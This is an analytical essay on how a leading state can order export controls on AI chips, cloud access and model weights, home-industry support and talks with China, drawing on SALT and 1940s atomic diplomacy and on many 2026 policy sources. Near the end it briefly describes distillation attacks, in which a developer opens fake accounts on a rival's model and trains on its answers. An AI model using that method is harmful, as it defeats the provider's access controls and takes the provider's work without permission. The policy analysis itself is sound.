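# Ordering export controls, competition and talks with a rival state that is developing advanced AI

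## The restrictions, the talks and the possible orders

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) can respond in several ways to a rival that is trying to catch up. It can use export controls, which are legal rules that forbid, or require a licence for, sending named goods, software, services or know-how abroad. It can build up its own industry to try to move faster. It can also talk to the rival about trade or about dangers that threaten them both. Most governments do some of each, so they must decide whether to be firm first and conciliatory later, seek an agreement before restricting anything, or do both at the same time. The order matters because each step changes what the rival does next. Cutting off the rival's access to chips may lead it to retaliate or learn to make its own, but if it can keep buying them through two years of talks, it may no longer need a deal.

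The main case is the United States and China. Together they control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to build and run the most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Why chips matter and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training a model means adjusting those numbers through an enormous number of multiplications, most of which a chip can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for video games, are good at this. One type of circuit in Nvidia's 2017 chips could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and their additions. Large AI data centres link many thousands of such chips. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing power used to train or run models.

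A country that can buy only older chips can still train a large AI model, but at a much higher cost. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, tracked Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which AI uses heavily, doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption took about 15 years to double. At those rates, a country limited to three-year-old chips needs more than four times as many of them, and nearly four times the electricity, to do the same work as the newest chips.

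No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones that AI developers use most, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them. Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group and a critic of broad controls, notes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that processors in general come from Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan, and memory from South Korea, Japan and China. The factories' machines come mostly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which draws patterns on silicon with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for it.

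With so few suppliers, a handful of governments can close the route. American law also applies to chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence even if it contains no American part, if the factory made it with American software, technology or essential equipment. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* sets out the details. The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own controls on machines, on terms they negotiated with Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

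Governments could try to restrict training data or algorithms instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual three reasons for preferring compute: large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, a seller can refuse to supply a chip, and anyone can count the operations it performs. Ansari also points out that controls rely on a government being able to check where a chip goes after the sale and who uses it, but the rules provide no way to do this.

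### What a government can restrict

Chips are the most familiar target. Under American rules, a chip above a set performance limit needs a licence to go to China. Nvidia and its competitor AMD responded by designing chips for China that fall just below the limit, so where the limit is set matters about as much as whether one exists. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times after a recent change in the rules. The current argument centres on the H200, which was Nvidia's second-best chip when President Trump announced in December 2025 that the company could sell it to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) covers the legal basis of that arrangement.

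Controls on chipmaking equipment apply one step earlier in the supply chain than controls on chips, and they limit what the rival can make for itself later rather than what it can buy this year. In April 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and a representative introduced a bill to tighten the controls on advanced machines and bring allied rules into line with them. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) singles out the Netherlands and Japan, since both produce key equipment for the Chinese market. If only American firms stop selling, Chinese factories can order from Dutch and Japanese firms instead.

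A company can also use chips without owning them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that "remote access" generally means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. American rules had left its status unsettled when the data centre was in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets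 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, citing TechCrunch, equates this to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A data centre in Malaysia that rents 1,000 of them to a Beijing company would exceed the limit even though the chips never enter China.

Finally, a government can restrict the models. It can limit access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or it can forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. The US Commerce Department limited access in June 2026, when it required the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost them without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A control on exporting weights was introduced in January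 2025, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights are the hardest item on the list to hold back because they are a file, and a licence requirement cannot recall them once a developer has published them.

### Licences, presumptions of denial and blacklists

Under a licence requirement, an exporter can still make a sale if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, approves it. BIS decides each application under a stated review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a licence unless something looks wrong. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers each application individually. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that this is the policy for applications under the new rule on data centres. Under a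 presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the exporter can show why the sale should be an exception, though BIS points out that exporters can always apply.

Officials have wide discretion over export licences. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, with a presumption of denial. In August it approved sales of the same chip in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen this easily are useful in a negotiation, but they also make it hard for the other side to know whether a restriction will stay in place.

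The blacklist is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, universities and other bodies rather than goods. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, revised November 2025), anyone who wants to send a listed body the specified items needs a licence, the usual exceptions mostly do not apply, and the government most often reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A listed firm can ask in writing for removal. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments considers the request, and the firm stays under restriction until the government publishes its removal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

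Putting a buyer on the blacklist does not physically stop it from getting chips. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s the month before, while blacklisted (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*).

China can also withhold export licences. Since April 2025 it has required them for several rare earth elements and for the magnets made from them, which are used in cars and missile guidance systems.

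### Competition at home, and what people mean by dialogue

"Competition at home" covers whatever a state does to strengthen its own position without taking anything from the rival. It can pay for research, chip factories and data centres, and ensure there is enough electricity to run them. It can loosen regulation so that companies move faster, or tighten it so that they have fewer accidents and leak fewer secrets. It can also promote exports to friendly states, so that they build on its technology and not the rival's. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed selling the whole range, from hardware to standards, to countries that join an American "AI alliance". Promoting exports is in tension with the controls. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for countries including Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there may be re-exported.

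"Dialogue" is the looser word, and can cover contact, bargaining and concessions. Contact means that officials exchange information. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, arranged contact in September 2026 when they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bargaining means that each side says what it would give and what it wants in return. A concession is something a state gives up that it could have kept. In July 2025, for instance, the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

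An agreement does not have to include concessions. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The chip controls stayed as they were, and Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", as PBS News reported in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

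So a state can open contact tomorrow and withhold concessions for years. Many disputes about order arise because one speaker means contact and the other means concessions. Suppose one official wants the United States to talk to China now, and another wants it to wait until its lead is secure. The United States can do what both want if the first means a telephone line for reporting accidents and the second means licences for better chips, but the officials disagree if both mean chip licences.

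The categories overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during the 2025 tariff talks. If so, the United States made a concession to keep the talks going, and China may have given nothing in return.

### The orders, with an invented example

"Pressure first" means the state tightens restrictions and widens its lead before it offers any concession. "Talks first" means it seeks an agreement before imposing new restrictions, and says it will impose them if the rival refuses. "Both at once" means it restricts and negotiates in the same period. It may link the two, so that progress on one depends on concessions in the other, or keep them separate.

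Imagine two countries, A and B. A has six times B's compute and sells chips to B. A wants inspectors in B's largest data centres, and B wants to keep buying chips. Both worry that one of them might mistake an AI-related accident for an attack. The next three years could go as follows.

| Order | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | A stops chip sales, builds data centres at home and keeps a line open for emergencies | A adds chipmaking machines and rented computing, and offers nothing | A offers licences for some chips if B admits inspectors |
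| Talks first | A goes on selling, proposes inspections and says that sales will stop in twelve months without a deal | B signs and sales continue, or B refuses and A stops them | A renews the deal, or keeps its restrictions and leaves the proposal open |
| Both at once, linked | A stops sales and names a price: 20,000 chips for each site that B opens | B opens five sites and A licenses 100,000 chips | B closes one site and A suspends the matching licences |
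| Both at once, kept apart | A stops sales while a separate team starts talks on accident warnings | A adds machines, and the warning talks carry on | The two sign a warning agreement, and the chip restrictions stay |

A and B can be in contact from the first year in every row. The rows differ in when A first offers something B wants and what A asks in return. Under "pressure first", A makes no such offer until year three. Under "talks first", A offers continued sales at once. Under "linked talks", A also starts with an offer but delivers it in stages. In the last row, A never offers chips, and B has to decide whether accident warnings are worth having without them.

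A's offer also changes while A waits. If chips keep improving at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, 100,000 top chips in year three will provide more than two and a half times as much computing as the same number in year one. But B may want them less by then, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to build its own. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the real controls have clearly sped up China's long-standing push for self-reliance.

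Governments seldom fit the table exactly. A government can begin with pressure over chips and with talks over military uses, or change course halfway through.

In early December 2026 the United States and China are holding talks while export controls are in force, and the link between the talks and the controls is vague. Washington has just restricted rented computing but still allows H200 sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time this year. A trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two may meet again in Miami this month, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times. Bessent considers the present chip restrictions sufficient. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser,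 has said that they will tighten if the government confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China, as Tao reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

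## Deciding whether a restriction is for denial or for bargaining

Before a government can decide when to offer a concession, it has to know which of its restrictions it would ever give up. It may want a restriction for denial, so that the rival goes without the technology whatever it offers in return. Or it may want a restriction for bargaining, hoping to win something by offering to lift it or threatening to impose it. Lifting a restriction meant for denial gives the rival what the government wanted to withhold. The government also can't bargain with a restriction it would never lift, because a rival that works this out will stop making offers.

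For leverage, the rival must also believe that the restriction will stay if it refuses the deal. Take countries A and B from the earlier example, where A stops chip sales and wants inspectors in B's data centres. B will refuse if it thinks that A will never resume sales. It will also refuse if it expects A's chipmakers to get the ban lifted by spring, since it could then buy the chips without accepting inspectors. A has to convince B that it is ready to keep the ban for years if B refuses and to lift it within days if B agrees.

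Some deals let a state lift a restriction without losing all the protection it gave. Suppose A banned chip sales to B because it feared that B would train an AI system for cyberattacks. If B lets inspectors check what its data centres are training, A can sell the chips and keep much of that protection. If B offers rare earth magnets instead, the deal does nothing to reduce the danger of cyberattacks.

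### Three questions for each restriction

A government can sort its restrictions before talks begin. For each one, it should identify what concession it would accept in return for lifting it, who has the power to lift it, and how long it would take to restore if the rival broke the deal. If officials can't name a concession, the restriction is for denial, even if ministers describe it differently in public. If only the legislature can lift a restriction, negotiators can't promise on their own that it will be lifted.

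For American restrictions on China, plausible answers look like this.

| Restriction | Concession that might be enough | Who could lift it | How fast it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on top chips | Inspectors in the data centres that use them, or nothing at all | BIS, unless Congress writes the ban into law | The rule in days, but China keeps the chips |
| Limit on older chips | Something smaller, such as steady licences for magnets | BIS, with the same proviso | The rule in days; China keeps chips that are already ageing |
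| Blacklist entry | Proof that the firm has changed its conduct | A committee of four departments | Days, but the firm may have stocked up |
| Rule on rented computing | Checks on who the customers are and what they train | BIS, with the same proviso | Hours, where an American company runs the data centre |

The last column separates them most. Washington can change a rule very quickly. As Triolo notes, it restricted the H20 and similar chips in April 2025 just by sending letters to their makers. But it can't get back chips that have already been sold. Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, stresses that each sale gives Chinese data centres a permanent capability outside American control. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, opposes trading the controls at all, but this permanence should also worry a government that wants to trade them, because China could take delivery of the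 chips and then break its promise.

Older chips carry less of this risk. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, in five years today's fastest chip will be about an eleventh as fast as the newest one. A mistaken sale therefore matters less each year, and an older chip is already behind the newest when it is sold.

Access to rented computing is the easiest to take back. Chung proposes that American cloud companies rent computing to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, because the owner can cut off access in a crisis, but the customer would keep any model it had already trained and copied out. The owner also has to know who the customer is to cut it off. Chung cites reports that iFlytek, a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips directly, used comparable ones through Amazon's cloud with the help of intermediaries. If a Malaysian firm owns the data centre, Washington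 may have to rely on withholding the next shipment of chips.

A blacklist entry is also awkward to trade, because it is supposed to reflect what a particular firm has done. If Washington removes the firm in return for minerals, other listed firms learn that they can wait for their government to negotiate their removal.

So rented computing suits bargaining best of the four, and top chips suit it worst.

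### Missile defence and multiple warheads in the SALT talks

The United States faced the same choice over nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which it held with the Soviet Union from 1969 to 1979. It was building new weapons while negotiating limits on them, and officials sometimes told Congress that a weapon was worth paying for because negotiators could trade it away. *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) uses "bargaining chip" for the practice of developing, deploying or keeping forces to have something to negotiate with. By 1977 the practice was familiar enough that *Political Science Quarterly* published a full-length article on it, Bresler and Gray's *The bargaining chip and SALT*.

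*The bargaining chip theory*, a Christian Science Monitor article by a participant in nuclear arms talks, says that nearly every major American nuclear programme of the period was called a bargaining chip at some point. The United States went on to deploy all of them in quantity except missile defence.

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a missile defence system with twelve planned sites, whose interceptors would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. That August a Senate amendment to cut off its funding failed by 50 votes to 51, with Vice President Agnew breaking the tie, as Woolf recounts in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020). When opponents tried again in 1970, the administration argued that negotiators needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Some members of Congress replied that research money would be enough. Others thought the United States would have nothing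 to trade unless it was committed to deploying the system, and they won.

The Soviets wanted a deal on missile defence. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each side defend only its capital, and Moscow quickly agreed, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history based on American archives. Two months later Moscow offered to sign a separate agreement on missile defence. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused because he wanted to use the American system to get limits on Soviet offensive missiles. In May 1971 the Soviets accepted some offensive limits alongside a missile defence treaty, which the two governments signed a year later. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a separate five-year agreement capped the number of missile launchers.

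Safeguard did gain the United States something, then, but Nixon thought he had given up very little for it. In June 1972 he told his secretary of state that Congress would never have approved another missile defence programme, so "we're not really giving anything away" (State Department transcript, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*). The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972) also state that full Safeguard could not get through Congress, and that even a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

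Woolf suspects that Soviet leaders knew this and gave Safeguard little weight. They may have wanted limits anyway because missile defence was expensive and might not work. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, gives more weight to the timing. Moscow rejected limits on missile defence in 1967 but signed a treaty accepting them less than five years later, after the United States had started building its own system. The quick Soviet agreement of April 1970 fits either explanation.

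Nixon treated multiple warheads quite differently. This technology let one missile send several warheads to different targets, so the United States could double or triple its warheads without building more missiles. A major justification was that multiple warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences, so a ban on defences would have removed much of the need for these warheads. In June 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency, proposed that the two countries stop where they were and ban both multiple warheads and missile defences. Nixon forbade him to put this to the Soviets.

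A ban also had to come before testing was finished. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but after that only inspectors at the launch sites could check how many warheads each missile carried, and the Soviets refused inspectors. The United States had made seven test flights by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House proposed a ban. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger attached inspections so that Moscow would refuse. The proposal would also have stopped testing, which the Soviets still needed to do. They answered with a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. In June, John McCloy, who chaired the government's advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that a ban might not be negotiable later if it was separated from the rest of the package. The United States finished testing that summer.

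The Soviets began testing their own multiple warheads in 1973 and deploying them the next year, on missiles that could carry a heavier load than the American ones. Kissinger was by then telling the head of the American delegation that without limits the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May 1973 he proposed that the Soviets stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused. Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him.

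Safeguard could be traded because Kissinger could name what he wanted in return and few people in Congress would miss it. But Nixon wanted multiple warheads for the advantage they gave. Hayes, writing before the archives opened, described them as a case in which a programme's momentum destroyed the chance of a ban, but the records Kieninger uses suggest that Nixon never meant to trade them.

### How restrictions and weapons gain defenders

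Hayes's explanation fits other weapons better. No sensible opponent will make concessions to get rid of a weapon that its owner plainly doesn't want. To make the weapon a credible bargaining chip, a government has to fund it, test it and tell the public that the country needs it. Officers and engineers then build careers on it, and some politicians and scholars come to believe that the country does need it. When the rival makes an offer, these people oppose the trade.

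This happened with modern cruise missiles, which began when the Nixon administration was looking for leverage in arms talks, as Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010). Kissinger approved the programme. By the mid-1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted a version for ships and submarines that could hit the Soviet port of Murmansk if the Soviets invaded northern Norway. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger complains about this plan and doubts that the weapon could destroy anything with a conventional warhead. By 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

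Defenders can also demand something in return for accepting a deal. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress rejected money for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made his support depend on similar spending, according to Krepon's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Moorer confirmed this in the broadcast *The United States and SALT* (1979), listing a submarine, a missile, a bomber and the cruise missile among the promised programmes. The agreements allowed these programmes. The Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, notes that they limited neither warheads nor the modernisation of existing weapons.

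Cooper's best example on the other side is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1979 the NATO allies announced that they would deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate equal limits in the meantime. The Soviets walked out when the deployments began, agreed in January 1985 to return, and signed a ban in December 1987. The United States destroyed 846 missiles. Woolf gives much of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Cooper answers that Moscow had agreed to return before he took over, and cites American officials who thought the deployments were essential. But those officials were judging their own policy, and the Soviet offers that led to the treaty came in 1986 and 1987, under Gorbachev. Still, the United States did give up weapons it had built and deployed. NATO had said from the start what it wanted and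 when it would act, and both sides gave up the same kind of missile.

Unlike missiles, which earn domestic firms money, export controls cost them sales. Nvidia, for example, would sell more if Washington relaxed the rules. Controls still gain defenders, some of them with commercial interests. Triolo notes that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, support the controls on the ground that democratic AI must prevail over autocratic AI. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers. American chip buyers could become defenders too under the proposed GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers meet domestic demand first. Congress matters more because it can write controls into law, and officials could then no longer drop them. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a series of export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining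 chip* (2026).

The controls may have defenders in China too. Triolo argues that they have made Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment more competitive. Those firms would lose customers if American equipment returned, so they have a reason to tell Beijing that having the controls lifted is not worth much.

### Whether chip controls are worth trading

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that chips are losing their value both as something to withhold and as something to trade. Smugglers already move them through third countries. Developers can also get more from the chips they have, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built a competitive model at low cost by managing memory better and training on artificial data. And a country gains from AI by using it widely, often with smaller models that don't need the best chips. Chatham House says the Biden and Trump administrations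 both made the mistake of seeing advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with.

Most of this is an argument against relying on chips for denial. Chips would also be worthless for bargaining if they were no longer scarce or useful, but the evidence doesn't show that. Buyers pay smugglers for them, which they wouldn't do if they could easily do without them. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies, and the approvals for nearly 900,000 American chips suggest that those companies still want them.

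Chatham House would add other layers of control: thresholds on training compute, limits on who can run a model and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to get around all of these at once. Controls on access to models and cloud computing would also be better for bargaining than controls on chips, because the owner can restore access quickly, although Chatham House does not make that argument.

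Chung reaches the same conclusion about bargaining from the opposite premise. He thinks chips matter so much that the United States should preserve China's shortage of them rather than give it up for a trade agreement.

An intermediate view is that the United States can safely make concessions on less advanced chips. Triolo sets out three options: ban all AI chips, keep the present limits, or adopt a sliding scale that lets American firms sell weaker chips while still restricting the most advanced. He prefers the sliding scale, with regular updates as the technology improves. American firms would keep revenue for research and see more of what Chinese industry is doing. Triolo proposes this as a standing policy, but a government could also ask for something in return each time it raised the limit.

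Two things limit what the United States could ask for in return for lesser chips. If a chip is safe to sell and American firms are eager to sell it, China may expect the licence without giving anything in return. Congress's weak support for Safeguard raised the same doubt about whether a concession was needed. Officials also can't easily know in advance which chips are the lesser ones. The H20 met the October 2023 limits, which were aimed mainly at training, but officials later decided that it was ideal for running trained models. The United States can therefore trade lesser chips for modest concessions, preferably in small instalments, but China will probably refuse if asked to accept inspectors.

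### What goes wrong when the purposes mix

If a government trades away a restriction that it has justified on security grounds, the rival learns that it can bargain over security rules. In the 2025 truce, Washington suspended a rule for a year that had extended the blacklist to listed firms' affiliates, and Beijing suspended controls on rare earths. Chung calls this exchange lopsided because China can use the year to build up its system for controlling rare earths, while front companies multiply and chips leak to forbidden users.

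Hayes wrote in 1974 that a state facing a bargaining chip needs one of its own, and that the two states then trade these without either giving up much. Triolo reports that Beijing is now building controls that mirror the American ones, including rules that apply outside China. Some of that would probably have happened anyway, but the truce gave China a reason to expect that new restrictions would benefit it.

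Allies have to decide whether to keep losing sales for a rule that Washington may drop. A Dutch or Japanese equipment maker gives up Chinese orders because its government accepts that the danger is real. If the United States then trades away its own controls for minerals, the ally has lost those sales and gained nothing from the deal. Chung argues that this prospect weakens allies' incentive to cooperate, and that they may hesitate to share intelligence if they think Washington could use it for its own trade deal. Chatham House adds that sudden changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Neither source names an ally that has stopped enforcing controls for this reason, so the argument remains a warning about incentives.

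Chung expects companies to keep up their business relationships in China if they think Washington will ease the rules. A firm that has seen one exception also has good reason to lobby for another and to design its next chip for the limit it hopes to get.

The opposite mistake is to defend a restriction so strongly that no one can lift it. Hayes saw this with ageing bombers and with American troops in Europe. Officials called both indispensable so that the Soviets would make concessions in return for their removal. If a president wants to trade access to an older chip next year, he shouldn't tell voters this year that selling it would put soldiers at risk.

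## Choosing between pressure first, talks first and both at once

Once a government knows which restrictions it would trade, it has to decide when to offer the trade. Several influential American writers on AI would wait. They want the United States to tighten its controls now, pull further ahead, and negotiate once China has given up hope of catching up. That plan works only if five things are true:

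1. The rival won't accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up.
2. Restrictions can widen the lead enough, and for long enough, to change its mind.
3. A rival left far behind will bargain rather than retaliate or attack.
4. The leader will then offer fair terms and keep to them.
5. The dangers of AI leave enough time for the wait.

If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They aren't independent, because a rival that is very far behind may be readier to bargain and also more tempted to attack, but the plan still needs all five to hold. If it fails, the conciliatory stage never comes, though the restrictions may still be worth having to deny the rival technology.

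"Estimating how long the lead and its bargaining value will last" tests premise 2. "Keeping economic pressure from leading to sabotage or war" tests premise 3. "Moving from pressure to conciliation" tests premise 4. Cold War history is relevant to premise 1, and recent forecasts are relevant to premise 5.

### What the lead would be for

The fullest version comes from Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. If the two countries start a dialogue, he wants it to cover only safety and leave export controls off the agenda. Meanwhile, the United States would close every loophole in the controls and extend its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects China to be frightened enough of American AI by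 then to want a deal that puts even modest limits on it. He thinks China would keep the deal because it would expect the United States to catch any cheating with its superior models.

In this plan, the United States eventually offers to limit its own AI. McGuire doesn't say which limits it should accept, and a country two years ahead has little need to accept any. His plan counts as pressure first, even though talks could begin at once, because the United States would concede nothing in the early talks.

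Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes a similar line and sketches two futures. In one, Washington tightens the controls, stops Chinese developers from copying American models, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other it does neither, and Chinese models stay a few months behind or overtake. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead, which would also give Washington leverage over trade and AI governance. It also favors a large lead because, in a close race, companies feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. The paper has detailed proposals for getting ahead but almost nothing on what to offer China afterwards.

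Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would use the lead differently. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he imagined the United States with a two-year lead, using six months of it to make its own systems safe. He admitted that this might not work. He repeats the idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), arguing that denying China chips and chipmaking machines would slow it for a few years and give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. He sees no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

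This version requires fewer assumptions. If the United States plans to use its lead to be more cautious at home, the lead must last, China must not attack, and companies must actually slow down when they have time to spare. The plan doesn't depend on China bargaining or the United States offering fair terms.

As a possible next step, Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to everyone else. Countries could join once they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China's present government could hardly meet that standard without changing fundamentally. The coalition idea goes back to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the relevant passage, in which military superiority is the stick and a share in AI's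 benefits is the carrot. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have reason to doubt that China would be offered fair terms.

The best-known early statement is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner was a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm. The essay proposes offering China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Unlike Amodei's coalition, the deal would leave the Chinese government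 in place.

Aschenbrenner thought an earlier treaty "fanciful". A country can safely agree to cut its nuclear missiles from many thousands to a few thousand, since a rival that cheats by building some more gains little. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, neither side can safely trust the other not to cheat. This is a serious argument against an early treaty, but it also applies to a late one, unless the loser is too far behind for cheating to help. The prospect of falling that far behind gives the loser a motive to act first, which Aschenbrenner recognised when he warned of "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

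Some of these people would profit from what they recommend. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and in its paper it asks Washington to promote American AI abroad and calls for action against distillation attacks. In these attacks, a developer opens fake accounts on a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Chipmakers have the opposite interest. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, reports that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States. Their trade association warned in 2023 that the controls could harm American industry without making the country safer. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates a customer for the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. When ChinaTalk's host put this argument to Amodei, he agreed that China would probably catch up in ten to fifteen years but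 thought that would be too late to matter.

### Whether a bigger lead makes a rival accept limits

McGuire defends premise 1 mainly with China's record. At the one official AI dialogue under Biden, China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. China did agree in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement did nothing to slow its AI development, and premise 1 is about limits that would slow it.

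McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He says Beijing still believes it can catch up because China also buys, rents and smuggles American chips and copies American models. This is a difficulty for his argument, since the controls would then have to close almost all of these routes before Beijing changed its mind.

The United States once had a much bigger lead. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go where they needed to, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United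 States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, then work out the controls. Truman wouldn't consider it, and in July he told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union later vetoed it in the Security Council and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

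Stalin's refusal fits the wording of premise 1, because he expected to catch up. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained details of the American design. But even the American monopoly didn't discourage him, and seeing what the bomb could do probably made him hurry. It is therefore hard to be confident that a lead of eighteen or twenty-four months would discourage Xi.

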